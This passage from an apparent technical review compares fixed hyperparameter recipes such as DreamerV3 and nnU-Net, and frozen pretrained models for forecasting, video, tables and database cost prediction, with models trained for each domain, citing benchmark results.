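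Free bits resolve a conflict in DreamerV3's world model, whose codes must hold enough detail to rebuild the observation but also be predictable. Earlier world models needed a different balance for each kind of image, because 3D scenes contain a lot of detail that is irrelevant to control, while in a simple game a few pixels can decide the outcome. DreamerV3 gives predictability little weight in training, and stops optimising it once the mismatch between the predicted and actual codes falls below 1 nat (about 1.44 bits). Training then focuses on detail.

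Hafner and colleagues removed the devices one at a time on 14 tasks. All helped on average, and free bits, together with a related balancing of the world model's losses, helped most. But each was critical in some tasks and could make no difference in others. A researcher with a single task could probably leave several out, but a configuration shared across tasks needs them all.

### One setting against tuned specialists

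Hafner and colleagues compared DreamerV3 with specialist algorithms, many of which other researchers had designed and tuned for a single benchmark. On the 57 Atari games, it beat MuZero, a strong algorithm that plans ahead, while using a fraction of the computing. On the 3D mazes, it did better than two specialists that had ten times as much experience. On the robot tasks, it matched the best results when learning from sensor readings and beat them when learning from images. On the Atari benchmark with limited training data, an algorithm called EfficientZero still held the record. Hafner and colleagues left it out of the ranking because it resets game levels early, which makes comparison difficult.

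The DreamerV3 paper also reports results for PPO, a widely used general-purpose algorithm, with one fixed configuration. The researchers tuned PPO's learning rate, batch size and exploration bonus to do well across all the domains, and checked that it matched a highly tuned published version on one benchmark. DreamerV3 beat it in every domain. The PPO comparison is the cleaner test of a shared configuration, because each algorithm kept the same settings on every benchmark.

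These are averages over many tasks, and the ranking can reverse in individual games. In the preprint's Atari results, MuZero scores 56,835 points in Alien, compared with DreamerV3's 10,977, and PPO scores 2,368 in Montezuma's Revenge, compared with DreamerV3's 1,852.

The Minecraft result attracted the most attention. An agent starts with nothing and gets one point for each of 12 items it has to obtain in turn, ending with a diamond. After 100 million steps, DreamerV3 averaged 9.1 points and PPO averaged 5.1. Two other algorithms, which the team had tuned for Minecraft, reached 7.1 and 6.3. All ten DreamerV3 agents found at least one diamond during training and no other agent found any, but by the end DreamerV3 obtained one in only 0.4 percent of episodes.

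### How fixed is the fixed configuration?

Two choices varied between benchmarks, the replay ratio and the size of the network. The replay ratio is the number of recorded steps the algorithm trains on for each new step it takes. In the preprint, it is 32 for the large Atari benchmark, 128 for the small one, 512 for the robot tasks and 1,024 for a set of small diagnostic tasks. The network has 12 million parameters for the robot tasks and 200 million elsewhere.

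Hafner and colleagues chose the replay ratio to fit the number of steps each benchmark allows. In their experiments, a higher ratio and a larger network both improved results predictably, so they treat the choice as a matter of how much computing to spend. That is a reasonable defence, but exempting the replay ratio is significant because the 2024 study of hyperparameter consistency found that the update period, a closely related setting, was among those that most needed retuning when the amount of training data changed.

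Later papers have varied in how much of DreamerV3's configuration they kept. *R2-Dreamer* (2026) changed how the world model learns its codes but kept nearly all the other settings. It used one configuration for several benchmarks, including Meta-World, a set of 50 robot tasks that Hafner and colleagues had not used. *DreamerV3 for Traffic Signal Control* (2025) had to adjust both the replay ratio and the network size. A small network worked with a wide range of ratios, but the largest one tested worked with a much narrower range, so more computing did not always help. *ForagerSim* (2026), which tests navigation in large simulated worlds, reduced the network from 200 million to 12 million parameters and also changed the batch size and the length of the training sequences. Such changes may only save computing, but they make it harder to say that these papers all ran the same DreamerV3 configuration.

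### A transferable procedure and a transferable model

DreamerV3 is a transferable procedure because it produces a good agent in a new task without a new hyperparameter search, apart from the exceptions above. A transferable model would be a trained agent that works in a new task with the weights it already has, which Hafner and colleagues did not test for. On Atari, they trained five separate agents for each of 57 games, 285 in total, and did not test any agent on a game other than its own. Keyon Vafa, a computer scientist at Harvard, accurately described the work in Scientific American (2025) as training "a single algorithm to perform well across diverse reinforcement-learning tasks". Hafner and colleagues name a single world model for all domains as a goal for future research.

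Minecraft generates a new world for every episode, so the Minecraft agents had to cope with landscapes they had never visited. But the same generator made the training worlds and the later ones, so this was generalisation within a domain.

In *Flying on Imagination*, Zanatta, Malczyk and Alexis (2026) measured both kinds of transfer with DreamerV3-style agents trained to fly a simulated quadrotor past five obstacles to a target. They used four training environments: one with a single fixed layout of obstacles, one with five fixed layouts, and two with continuously varying layouts. When they searched for hyperparameters in each environment separately, the best settings differed only in the size of one part of the code, and they concluded that one configuration would serve for all four.

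The trained agents transferred much less well. The agent trained on a single fixed layout reached its target in 99.5 percent of flights in that layout, in 72.5 and 75.0 percent where obstacles varied continuously, and in 54.5 percent in a new test environment with ten randomly placed obstacles. The agents trained on varying layouts reached their targets in 72.0 and 67.0 percent of flights in the new environment. On a real drone, the fixed-layout agent failed in a corridor with a different shape and different obstacles, while the other three succeeded. All four agents came from nearly identical recipes, so the recipe's stability did not predict which agent would cope with a change.

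Prasanna, Farid and colleagues (2024), in *Dreaming of Many Worlds*, point out that work on Dreamer had aimed at high returns in individual environments. They kept DreamerV3's default hyperparameters and tested whether a trained agent could handle unfamiliar physics, such as a new pole length or a change in gravity. The recipe already worked in each environment, but to make the model transfer better, they had to change its design by feeding these physical values into the world model.

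### nnU-Net: fixed rules, new configurations

DreamerV3 keeps its hyperparameters the same in every task. nnU-Net keeps a set of rules the same, and the rules produce a new configuration for each dataset. It is a program for medical image segmentation, which means marking the parts of a scan that belong to a structure such as a kidney or a tumour. Isensee, Jaeger and colleagues (2019), in *Automated Design of Deep Learning Methods for Biomedical Image Segmentation*, divide its settings into three groups:

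- Blueprint parameters are the same everywhere. They include the basic network design (a U-Net, which shrinks an image and then enlarges it again), the initial learning rate of 0.01 and the 1,000 rounds of training.
- Inferred parameters follow from rules that take the dataset's properties as input, such as the size of the scans and the distance between neighbouring points. A larger scan calls for larger patches, the pieces that the network processes at once. Larger patches need a deeper network and more memory, so the rules reduce the batch size until everything fits on the graphics processor.
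- Empirical parameters come from trying alternatives. By default nnU-Net trains three versions of the network, one for flat slices and two for 3D volumes. It tests them by cross-validation, training five times and each time holding back a different fifth of the training cases. It then keeps the best version or combination.

Isensee and colleagues developed nnU-Net's rules on ten datasets and applied them unchanged to nine others. nnU-Net set a new best result in 29 of the 49 segmentation tasks across all 19 datasets. Only the nine later datasets test whether the rules carry over, but the count of 29 covers both groups.

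nnU-Net's developers also tested nine variations of the blueprint, such as a different loss function, on the ten original datasets. Five of the variations came first on at least one dataset, but none helped consistently, and the original blueprint ranked first overall. A researcher with only one of those datasets could easily have published an "improvement" that did not hold on the others. *nnU-Net Revisited* (2024) found that many claims to have beaten nnU-Net did not survive a careful comparison, because they relied on weak baselines, too few datasets or unequal computing resources. U-Nets configured with nnU-Net still performed best.

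Automatic configuration can still involve per-domain tuning. nnU-Net needs no manual tuning and avoids the long automatic searches that other systems run for each new task, but it chooses among its three networks by their scores on labelled cases from the target domain, which is a small amount of tuning in the ordinary sense. *Auto-nnU-Net* (2025) goes further and searches over hyperparameters and architectures for every dataset. Even DreamerV3 adapts its configuration slightly, since it divides returns by a number that depends on the task. The boundary between fixed and tuned methods is therefore gradual, and saying which choices depend on target data is more informative than calling a method "fixed".

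| Method | Stays the same in a new domain | Depends on data from the new domain |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | Most hyperparameters and the rule for rescaling returns | Weights and the amount of rescaling |
| nnU-Net | Blueprint and rules | Weights, patch size, batch size, network depth and the choice among three networks |
| Auto-nnU-Net | Search method | Weights and the outcome of the search |
| Frozen model | Everything, including the weights | Nothing in the model |

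Recent comparisons test nnU-Net against networks that start from pretrained weights. *nnFoundation* (2026), a pretrained model for 3D radiology, scored higher than nnU-Net in four comparisons with limited computing, by 0.019 to 0.062 on average over 34 datasets. Most of these gaps are small, given that nnU-Net starts from random weights on every dataset.

The gap is clearer when the images come from another hospital. Kutlusan and Li (2026), in *Medical Image Segmentation*, trained U-Nets with the nnU-Net recipe for colonoscopy, breast ultrasound and photographs of skin lesions, and compared them with DINOv2, a network pretrained on 142 million ordinary images and then adapted to each task. On held-out images from the training source, the U-Nets were competitive when training data were plentiful and drew more precise boundaries. On all eight external test sets, the adapted DINOv2's segmentations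 overlapped more with the experts' outlines. Those eight sets are not fully independent, since the images in one also appear in another, and two of the skin sets come from the same archive as the training data. Still, a recipe that configures itself well for each source does not make the resulting models robust to images from elsewhere.

### How tuning can reverse a ranking

Which algorithm appears better can depend on whether researchers tune each algorithm separately for each environment or use one setting for all of them. Suppose two algorithms each have two settings, A and B, and run in three environments, with invented scores from 0 to 1.

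| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Environment 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm 1, setting A | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Algorithm 1, setting B | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Algorithm 2, setting A | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Algorithm 2, setting B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

If the researcher tunes separately for each environment, algorithm 1 uses setting A in the first two environments and setting B in the third. It scores 0.90, 0.80 and 0.70, an average of 0.80. Algorithm 2 scores 0.75, 0.70 and 0.75, an average of 0.73, so algorithm 1 wins. If each algorithm must use one setting throughout, algorithm 1 does best with A and averages 0.63, while algorithm 2 averages 0.72 with either setting and wins.

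Both rankings are correct, the first for someone who can tune in every new environment and the second for someone who cannot. Published comparisons often report the first, and readers may mistake it for the second. *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning* (Adkins, Bowling and White, 2024) examines several variants of PPO that rescale their data in different ways, and concludes that some of the reported improvements may come from a heavier reliance on tuning.

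### The cross-environment benchmark, step by step

Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2024), in *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning*, turned the shared-setting comparison into a standard procedure:

1. Run each algorithm with every candidate setting in every environment, a few times each (three runs can be enough).
2. Convert the scores to a common scale, because one environment may award hundreds of points and another only penalties. A run's new score is the share of all recorded runs in that environment, from every algorithm and setting, that did worse. A score of 0.25 means that the run beat a quarter of them.
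3. For each algorithm, select the one setting with the highest average over all the environments.
4. Run that setting many more times in every environment and report the new results.

The fourth step matters because the winner of a noisy contest usually owes something to luck. Fresh runs remove that advantage.

They tried the procedure on six small control problems with four algorithms, two using neural networks and two using simpler, hand-designed features. One of the networks, DeepQ, looked reliable when tuned separately for each environment. With one shared setting, it did worse than random actions in two of the six environments, because the setting that was best on average worked badly in those two. The ranking of the four algorithms was the same either way, so the reversal in the invented example can happen but doesn't always. Scores still fell with the shared setting, in some cases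 by almost 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The procedure also gave stable answers. Patterson and colleagues ran every combination 250 times to establish the true order of the algorithms, then simulated 10,000 smaller studies by drawing from those runs. With three tuning runs per combination, the shared-setting procedure found the correct overall order every time. Studies that tuned separately with three runs reported a wrong order in 47 percent of cases for one environment and 54 percent for another. Even with 30 runs, the error rates were 22 and 14 percent. Part of this advantage arises because an average over six environments is less noisy than a result in one. The shared-setting procedure was less consistent about individual environments.

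Earlier researchers had disagreed about whether a robot-control algorithm explores better when the random noise added to its actions drifts gradually or is independent at each step. Patterson and colleagues compared the two in a larger trial, using one shared setting per variant across 28 simulated tasks, and found no meaningful difference. None of the five algorithms they tested in the two trials performed well under a shared setting, but DreamerV3 was not among them.

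### Testing a configuration on held-out tasks

A "fixed" configuration may have been tuned on the same tasks used to score it. If developers try ideas on 150 tasks and keep whatever works best on average, they have tuned on all 150. The benchmarks helped to shape DreamerV3 in this sense. Hafner and colleagues write that they rejected other ways of normalising returns because they found no stable hyperparameters for them across domains, and rejected an alternative to symlog because it was less effective on average across domains. But one setting is much harder to overfit to 150 varied tasks than to a single task. Minecraft was also close to a held-out test, because training there took too long for extensive tuning and the team used the defaults.

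The benchmark of Patterson and colleagues has the same limitation, because it selects and scores a setting in the same environments. In the invented example, suppose we choose each algorithm's setting from two environments and score it in the third, with each environment taking a turn as the third. Algorithm 1 ends up with the worse setting every time and scores 0.60, 0.50 and 0.20, an average of 0.43. Its shared-setting average of 0.63 therefore overstated how well it would do in a new environment. Algorithm 2 scores 0.70 every time. Patterson and colleagues found a similar problem in real data. When they chose settings in two of their six environments and scored them in all six, the order of the algorithms varied widely depending on which two they had used.

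In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) trained 162,864 agents on 114 datasets, using algorithms that learn from recordings of behaviour instead of live trial and error. To derive a default for an algorithm, they pooled the best tenth of its runs from each environment and took the median value of each numerical hyperparameter. They then tested these defaults in 25 environments not used to derive them.

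On a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 1 is the average performance in the recordings, the standard defaults of a popular software library scored 0.47, the new defaults 0.70, and full tuning in the target environment 0.93. The new defaults therefore gave half the benefit of tuning without using the target environment to choose any setting. The remaining gap shows that good settings differ between environments. Omi and colleagues found that environments often differ even in which hyperparameter matters most.

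Their result also suggests how to test a claim like DreamerV3's. Developers would fix the code, the hyperparameters and any rule for choosing the replay ratio before anyone selects the test tasks. They would then report the fixed configuration's score alongside the scores from an ordinary default and from full tuning on the target. The test tasks also need to be unrelated to the earlier ones. For example, a maze should not be a test task if the same maze with a different reward helped to set the defaults. Omi and colleagues took this precaution in another experiment, on predicting which algorithm will suit a dataset, where they removed every variant of the target environment together.

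## Does one frozen model match models trained for each domain?

DreamerV3 and nnU-Net provide a recipe, so the user still has to train a new model in every domain. A frozen model removes that step but may be less accurate. To measure the difference, researchers train a separate model in the target domain and compare the two.

### The per-domain model as a yardstick

The natural comparison for a frozen model is a model trained for the domain, because that is what the user would otherwise build. For example, a shop chain with three years of sales records can train a forecaster on them or give them to a frozen forecaster as input. If the frozen forecaster beats a crude rule such as "repeat last week", it has some skill, but the chain might still do better by training its own.

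The comparison is uneven because the two models learn from different data. The per-domain model learns from labelled target examples, sometimes many thousands. The frozen model relies on pretraining, often on billions of data points, and sometimes also gets target data in context. In forecasting, both models usually get the same target history, but the per-domain model trains on it while the frozen model takes it as input. In image classification, the frozen model often gets only the class names.

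A win for the frozen model therefore shows that its pretraining helped more than the target labels available in that test. It doesn't show that its network design is better, because the models usually differ in both design and pretraining data. Chen and Wang recommend testing the same architecture with and without external pretraining where possible.

The gap to a per-domain model can be written as a ratio of errors on the same test data:

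G = E(frozen) / E(per-domain)

A value of 0.8 means that the frozen model's error is 20 percent lower, and 1.2 means it is 20 percent higher. For accuracies, it is simpler to give the difference in percentage points.

Forecasting benchmarks rarely include G. They usually divide each model's error on a task by that of seasonal naive, a rule that repeats the value from the same point in the last cycle, such as last Monday's sales for this Monday. They then combine the ratios from n tasks with a geometric mean, the nth root of their product. Dividing the frozen model's score by the per-domain model's score cancels out the seasonal naive errors and gives G. If a frozen model scores 0.70 and a per-domain model 0.85 on the same tasks, G is 0.70 / 0.85 = 0.82.

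The result depends heavily on which per-domain model is the yardstick. A poorly tuned one can make almost any frozen model look good.

### How a frozen forecaster works

Chronos, which researchers at Amazon published in 2024, treats forecasting as a language problem. A language model predicts the next word from the words so far, and Chronos predicts the next value from the values so far. Suppose a café's coffee sales over eight periods are 20, 40, 60, 40, 20, 40, 60, 40. Chronos forecasts the next period as follows:

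1. It divides the values by their average size, 40, which gives 0.5, 1.0, 1.5, 1.0 and so on.
2. It sorts each scaled value into one of a fixed set of intervals, or bins, and replaces it with the bin's number. These numbers are its tokens, which play the part of words.
3. A transformer takes the tokens as input and gives every bin a probability of containing the next value. Here a well-trained network would favour the bin around 0.5.
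4. The program draws a bin at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the history and repeats the process until it reaches the end of the forecast period.
5. It generates many such futures, converts them back into cups of coffee (0.5 × 40 = 20) and uses their spread as a measure of uncertainty.

None of these steps changes the model's weights. The history affects the forecast through scaling and attention. A power station with readings of 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 4,000 megawatts would produce the same tokens as the café, so patterns learned from one kind of series can apply to another. Binning loses precision because all values in a bin get the same token. Many later models, including Chronos-2, instead group neighbouring values into patches and keep them as real numbers.

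Fitted forecasters differ in how they use the same history. Auto-ARIMA, a standard statistical method, estimates a few coefficients from each series. PatchTST, a transformer with about a million weights, is trained on all the series in one dataset and must be retrained for each new one.

### Results on GIFT-Eval and fev-bench

GIFT-Eval, a benchmark from Salesforce, has 97 forecasting tasks with data from energy, health, retail and other fields. Another benchmark, *fev-bench* (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025), has 100 tasks from 96 datasets. In 46 of the tasks, the data include covariates, which are additional variables such as prices or promotions.

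Both benchmarks score two things. The first is a single best guess for each future value. The mean absolute scaled error (MASE) takes the average size of the misses and divides it by the average miss of seasonal naive on the series' own history. The other is a range of outcomes, which forecasters express as quantiles. The actual value should fall below the 90 percent quantile nine times out of ten. For a quantile q, the loss is:

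2 · max{ q · (actual − forecast), (1 − q) · (forecast − actual) }

If the 90 percent quantile is 100 and the actual value is 120, the loss is 2 × 0.9 × 20 = 36. If the actual value is 80, the loss is only 2 × 0.1 × 20 = 4, because a high quantile should lie above most outcomes.

The table gives errors relative to seasonal naive, so lower is better. The GIFT-Eval figures come from *Don't Learn the Shape* (Honda, 2026), and most of them were originally taken from the public leaderboard. Shchur and colleagues publish "skill scores", the percentage by which a model's error is lower than that of seasonal naive, which are converted to relative errors here.

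| Forecaster | Use of target history | GIFT-Eval, best guess | GIFT-Eval, quantiles | fev-bench, best guess | fev-bench, quantiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | Input only | 0.698 | 0.485 | 0.645 | 0.527 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | Input only | 0.705 | 0.490 | 0.698 | 0.578 |
| Chronos-Bolt | Input only | 0.808 | 0.574 | 0.735 | 0.611 |
| PatchTST | Training | 0.849 | 0.587 | – | – |
| TFT | Training | 0.915 | 0.605 | 0.795 | 0.678 |
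| CatBoost | Training | – | – | 0.763 | 0.770 |
| Seasonal naive | Copied forward | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

On GIFT-Eval, Chronos-2's error was 18 percent lower than PatchTST's for point forecasts and 17 percent lower for quantile forecasts. On fev-bench, its error was 15 percent lower than that of CatBoost, a method based on decision trees, for point forecasts, and 22 percent lower than that of TFT, another transformer, for quantile forecasts. Some of the researchers who built fev-bench also built Chronos-2, but its lead is similar on GIFT-Eval, which Salesforce built.

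The older Chronos-Bolt has a much smaller lead, with 4 percent less error than CatBoost on fev-bench's point forecasts and 2 percent less than PatchTST on GIFT-Eval's quantile forecasts. Only the newer frozen forecasters are clearly more accurate than these fitted models.

The measured advantage of a frozen model depends on which fitted models it is compared with. Chen and Wang's snapshot of GIFT-Eval from July 2026 lists the same quantile score for Chronos-2, 0.485, but its best fitted model is N-BEATS, at 0.816, so the frozen model appears to cut the error by 41 percent. The snapshot omits PatchTST, and including it lowers the figure to 17 percent.

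Chen and Wang also found that GIFT-Eval's own procedures may have put some fitted models at a disadvantage. If a statistical method ran past the time limit, the benchmark used the seasonal naive result instead. Some neural models produce only a point forecast, and the benchmark used that value for every quantile, which worsens their quantile scores. However, overlap between pretraining data and the test series can make frozen models look better than they are.

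Newer frozen models have improved the scores, but not all comparisons measure the gap between them and models trained for each domain. *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, published in October 2026, divides GIFT-Eval's short-range tasks into eight structural categories, and in each one TimesFM 3.0's error was between 51 and 70 percent of seasonal naive's. The paper's other baselines are also simple rules, such as extending a straight line. *t0* (2026), which introduces another frozen model, describes the traditional statistical systems on the public leaderboards as "systematically outperformed". The leading frozen models have similar scores. The larger of two t0 results would rank third among them on GIFT-Eval, with a quantile score 4 percent worse than the best.

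One comparison in Honda's table keeps the architecture and pretraining the same. TTM-R3, a small forecaster with about a million weights, scored 0.724 on best guesses and 0.520 on quantiles when frozen. After fine-tuning on each dataset, it scored 0.713 and 0.511, improvements of less than 2 percent. For this model, at least, training on the target data added little to what pretraining and the history already provided.

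### FLAIR: a fitted forecaster that wins on one measure

Honda's own method, FLAIR, shows that fitting can still win, and with very few numbers. It is for series with a regular cycle, such as hourly electricity use. FLAIR arranges the data in a grid with 24 rows, one for each hour, and a column for each day. It then separates two things:

- The shape is the share of the day's total that falls in each hour. FLAIR averages the shares from the last two days and keeps them fixed.
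- The level is the total for each day. FLAIR forecasts it with a small regression that starts from the assumption that tomorrow will be like today and departs from it if the data give reason to.

FLAIR forecasts each hour by multiplying the level, the total it expects for the day, by that hour's usual share. If it expects a total of 2,400 kilowatt-hours tomorrow and the hour from 8 p.m. usually takes 6 percent, it forecasts 144 kilowatt-hours for that hour. For an hourly series, FLAIR estimates 28 numbers: 24 for the shape, three for the regression and one for a transformation of the data. Honda kept all other settings the same for every series, so FLAIR is a fixed configuration with very little to train.

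The table gives Honda's results on 25 datasets that the Chronos team used to test frozen forecasters. Errors are again relative to seasonal naive. The last column gives the weighted quantile loss (WQL), which is the quantile loss summed over all series and divided by their total size.

| Forecaster | Fitted to each series? | MASE (best guess) | WQL (quantiles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAIR | Yes | 0.678 | 0.716 |
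| AutoTBATS | Yes | 0.744 | 0.860 |
| Auto-ARIMA | Yes | 0.865 | 0.742 |
| Chronos-Bolt | No | 0.791 | 0.624 |
| Moirai-Base | No | 0.812 | 0.637 |
| Chronos-Large | No | 0.821 | 0.650 |
| Chronos-Small | No | 0.830 | 0.665 |
| TimesFM | No | 0.879 | 0.711 |

FLAIR beat all five frozen models on MASE, with 14 percent less error than the best of them, but lost to all five on WQL, with 15 percent more error than the best. AutoTBATS, an older statistical method, shows the same reversal.

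The two measures differ in two ways, and either could cause the reversal. First, MASE scores a single predicted value, while WQL scores the predicted range of outcomes. FLAIR's ranges are unreliable on some datasets. Its 80 percent interval should contain the actual value 80 percent of the time, but Honda found that it did so 65 percent of the time for road traffic and 96 percent for exchange rates. Second, MASE rescales each series, while WQL gives more weight to series with large values, as Shchur and colleagues point out. Honda's results don't separate the two effects. On this evidence, a user who needs one number for each day might prefer FLAIR, while someone deciding how much spare stock to hold needs the upper quantiles and might prefer a frozen model.

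The counter-case also covers only older frozen models, because its comparison does not include Chronos-2. On GIFT-Eval, FLAIR scored 0.838 on point forecasts and 0.587 on quantile forecasts, about level with PatchTST. FLAIR beat the original large version of Chronos on both measures, but Chronos-2 had 17 percent less error than FLAIR on both.

Honda also grouped the GIFT-Eval tasks by how well one repeated shape with a changing level describes the series, on a scale from 0 to 1. FLAIR had a lower error than Chronos-Bolt in 62 percent of the 21 tasks scoring above 0.9, and in 13 to 22 percent of the tasks in each of the other four groups. In a few of the highly regular tasks, which use readings taken every ten seconds from business computer systems, Chronos-Bolt's error was about three to four times that of seasonal naive. A frozen model can therefore fail badly on a series that a simple rule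 forecasts well.

FLAIR did worse than seasonal naive in 19 of the 97 tasks, typically because the series had few complete cycles or a weak seasonal pattern. When the target series has little history or regular structure, a model has little to fit, so pretraining matters more.

A user can check both properties in the history and choose a method before forecasting. Honda tested a rule that uses FLAIR for very regular series with at least 50 complete cycles, and Chronos-Bolt for everything else. On 93 tasks, the rule scored 0.754 on best guesses, compared with 0.806 for Chronos-Bolt alone and 0.830 for FLAIR alone. Choosing the better method for each task with hindsight would have scored 0.729. The method with the better average can therefore still be the worse choice on many tasks.

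### Familiar styles, unfamiliar actions and other sensors

Frozen models do best when the target resembles their pretraining data. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides a clear example. It tested frozen models on two collections of video clips. HAC has seven actions performed by humans, animals or cartoon characters, and each kind of performer is a domain. EPIC-Kitchens has eight actions that people filmed from their own point of view in three kitchens, and each kitchen is a domain.

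The frozen models were three versions of CLIP and two of Qwen2.5-VL, a language model that also accepts images and video. The researchers did not train them on either collection. They compared the frozen models with ERM and other methods trained on the source domains, and with a per-domain model they call the Oracle. All the trained models in this comparison used video and sound. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

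| Model | Training on the collection | HAC | EPIC-Kitchens |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, largest version | None | 91.1 | 33.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 3 billion weights | None | 74.7 | 39.7 |
| ERM | Other domains | 68.9 | 59.8 |
| Best specialised method | Other domains | 71.0 | 64.9 |
| Per-domain model | Target domain | 92.8 | 71.1 |

On HAC, the largest CLIP model came within 1.7 points of the per-domain model, and it scored slightly higher on human performers, 93.8 percent against 92.8. Training on the other domains helped much less. ERM scored 53.4 percent on cartoons, compared with 83.9 for CLIP. CLIP's training images probably included many drawings of animals and people, so cartoons were much closer to its training data than to ERM's, which consisted of clips of real humans and animals.

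On EPIC-Kitchens, the best frozen model scored 31.3 points below the per-domain model and 20.1 below ERM. ERM was trained on two kitchens and tested on the third, so it had no data from the target domain either. But it did have labelled examples of the same eight actions from the same point of view. The frozen models' deficit therefore comes largely from the task and only partly from the change of kitchen. Actions such as opening and closing can look almost the same in a single frame, and web captions seldom describe such small movements.

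A larger model did not solve the problem. The 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL scored higher than the smaller one on HAC (87.0 percent) but lower on EPIC-Kitchens (35.7 percent).

With other sensors, there may be no frozen model to compare. Dong and colleagues also tested the diagnosis of faults in electric motors from vibration and sound, but CLIP and Qwen2.5-VL have no score on this task because they do not accept vibration signals or raw audio. A model trained for each domain was right 99.9 percent of the time, compared with 78.2 percent for the best specialised method and 69.9 percent for ERM. An engineer with such a sensor has to train a model or find one with suitable pretraining, and the gap between 78.2 and 99.9 percent is a strong reason to collect labels from the motor being diagnosed.

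### Tables: labelled target rows as input

The comparison is more even for tables, because the frozen model and the model trained for the domain receive the same labelled rows. A typical table has one row per patient, columns such as age and blood pressure, and a column to predict, such as whether the patient developed diabetes. The usual approach is to train a set of decision trees on the labelled rows with software such as XGBoost, LightGBM or CatBoost.

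TabPFN instead takes the labelled rows as part of its input. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) describes how this type of model, a prior-fitted network, works. The developers write a program that generates millions of artificial tables, each with its own hidden rule linking the columns to the label. The network receives some rows of each table with labels and others without, and training adjusts its weights to predict the missing labels. The developers then freeze the weights. A user supplies a real table in the same format and gets predictions in a single pass.

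This procedure approximates a calculation from Bayesian statistics:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) · p(θ | D) dθ

Here D is the set of labelled rows, x is the new row, y is its label and θ is a possible rule. The formula averages the predictions of all possible rules, giving more weight to those that fit the labelled rows. The artificial tables determine how much weight each rule starts with.

TabPFN is zero-shot only in the sense that its weights stay frozen. It relies on in-context data, often a lot of it, and could not make a useful prediction without labelled rows, because it has no other information about what the label means.

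Frozen table models now match the accuracy of models trained for each table and often exceed it. The standard comparison is TabArena, a public benchmark that ranks methods on many tables. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), the technical report on the September 2026 models, reports that the best of them beat one configuration of AutoGluon 1.6 on 79 percent of TabArena's data splits and another on 82 percent. AutoGluon trains and combines many models for each table, so it is a strong baseline. But AutoGluon 1.6 also includes frozen table models among its components, so the comparison doesn't fully separate frozen models from per-domain ones. The percentages also don't measure the size of the wins.

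Results on single tables are more mixed. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) compares TabPFN-3, an earlier version, with tree methods on medical data. On a scale where 1 is perfect, TabPFN-3 scored higher on diabetes (0.842 against 0.828 for XGBoost), heart disease and breast cancer. It scored lower on two large collections of intensive-care records, MIMIC (0.792 against 0.819) and eICU (0.759 against 0.792). The differences on diabetes and heart disease are smaller than the variation between repeated runs, while those on the intensive-care data are several times larger than that variation. Trees may gain more from additional rows, but the experiment did not vary the number of rows, and the tables differ in other ways too.

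The difference can also be too small to show which approach is better. On the kick table, *Beyond IID* (2026) reports a test error of 0.228 for TabPFN-2.6 without tuning and 0.230 for the best trained methods after tuning and combining several models, but the variation between runs was about 0.03. The frozen model still has an advantage in such cases because the user can skip the tuning.

The labelled rows need to come from the target domain. In the artificial tables used in pretraining, the rows with and without labels follow the same distribution, so the network was not trained to handle a difference between them. If a hospital supplies labelled rows from its old scanner and asks for predictions on images from the new one, the frozen model has the same problem as a classifier trained on the old scanner's data. Nguyen and colleagues warn that its accuracy can fall without any visible sign.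 They also tested a version pretrained on artificial tables whose rules change over time. Across 14 datasets, it did not remove the loss of accuracy, and it increased the loss on some, including PACS.

A time series can also be laid out as a table, with a row for each point in time and columns for features such as the time of year. On fev-bench, a version of TabPFN that uses such tables had 8 percent lower error on point forecasts than CatBoost, which was trained on each task. It did worse than Chronos-2, which was pretrained on time series.

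Frozen models have a clearer advantage over models trained for each dataset when the task is to fill gaps in a series. *TS-ICL* (Le Naour, Nabil and Petralia, 2026) tested this on 33 datasets, removing either scattered points or whole days from four-week windows. Two frozen table models did much better than SAITS and BRITS, neural networks trained separately on each dataset. The paper's own frozen model, pretrained on a mixture of real and artificial series, had 17 percent less error than one of the table models. The missing values usually have known values on both sides, which makes the in-context data unusually informative.

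### Databases and the cost of target data

Sometimes the main objection to a per-domain model is the time it takes to collect its training data. For example, a database system can carry out the same query in several ways, such as reading a whole table or looking up rows through an index, and it needs to estimate how long each would take. A learned cost model makes this estimate from past queries. The usual kind trains on a single database, so the owner first has to run a large set of training queries on it, which can take many hours, and may have to run them again when the data change.

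Hilprecht and Binnig (2022), in *Zero-Shot Cost Models for Out-of-the-box Learned Cost Prediction*, trained one model on queries from many databases and applied it to databases it had not trained on. The difficulty is that names and values do not carry over, since a column called "price" in one database has no counterpart in another. Their model therefore describes a query through properties that exist everywhere, such as the number of rows in a table, the width of a row and the type of data in a column. It works in three steps:

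1. It represents the plan for a query as a graph, with nodes for the operations, tables, columns and filter conditions.
2. A small neural network turns the properties of each node into a list of numbers, and the model passes these along the graph from the tables up to the final operation.
3. Another small network converts the result into a predicted run time.

The number of rows each operation will produce depends on the database's contents, so the model takes an estimate of that number as input. This keeps the database-specific part separate from the part that transfers to other databases.

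Hilprecht and Binnig measure accuracy with the Q-error, the factor by which a prediction is too high or too low. If a query takes 10 seconds, predictions of 5 and 20 seconds both have a Q-error of 2. Their frozen model needed no queries run on the target database, yet on a range of databases it made more accurate predictions than earlier learned models trained on the target. Fine-tuning it with a small number of queries from the target made its predictions more accurate still. A database's owner can therefore start with the frozen model and collect target data only if its predictions are too inaccurate.

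Frozen models can be faster or slower to run than models trained for each domain. On fev-bench, Chronos-2 took a median of 0.8 seconds per 100 series, while TFT took 829 seconds to train and forecast. But the time-series version of TabPFN took 109 seconds, nearly four times as long as CatBoost took to train and predict. FLAIR completed all 97 GIFT-Eval tasks in 22 minutes on one laptop processor core, without a graphics processor.

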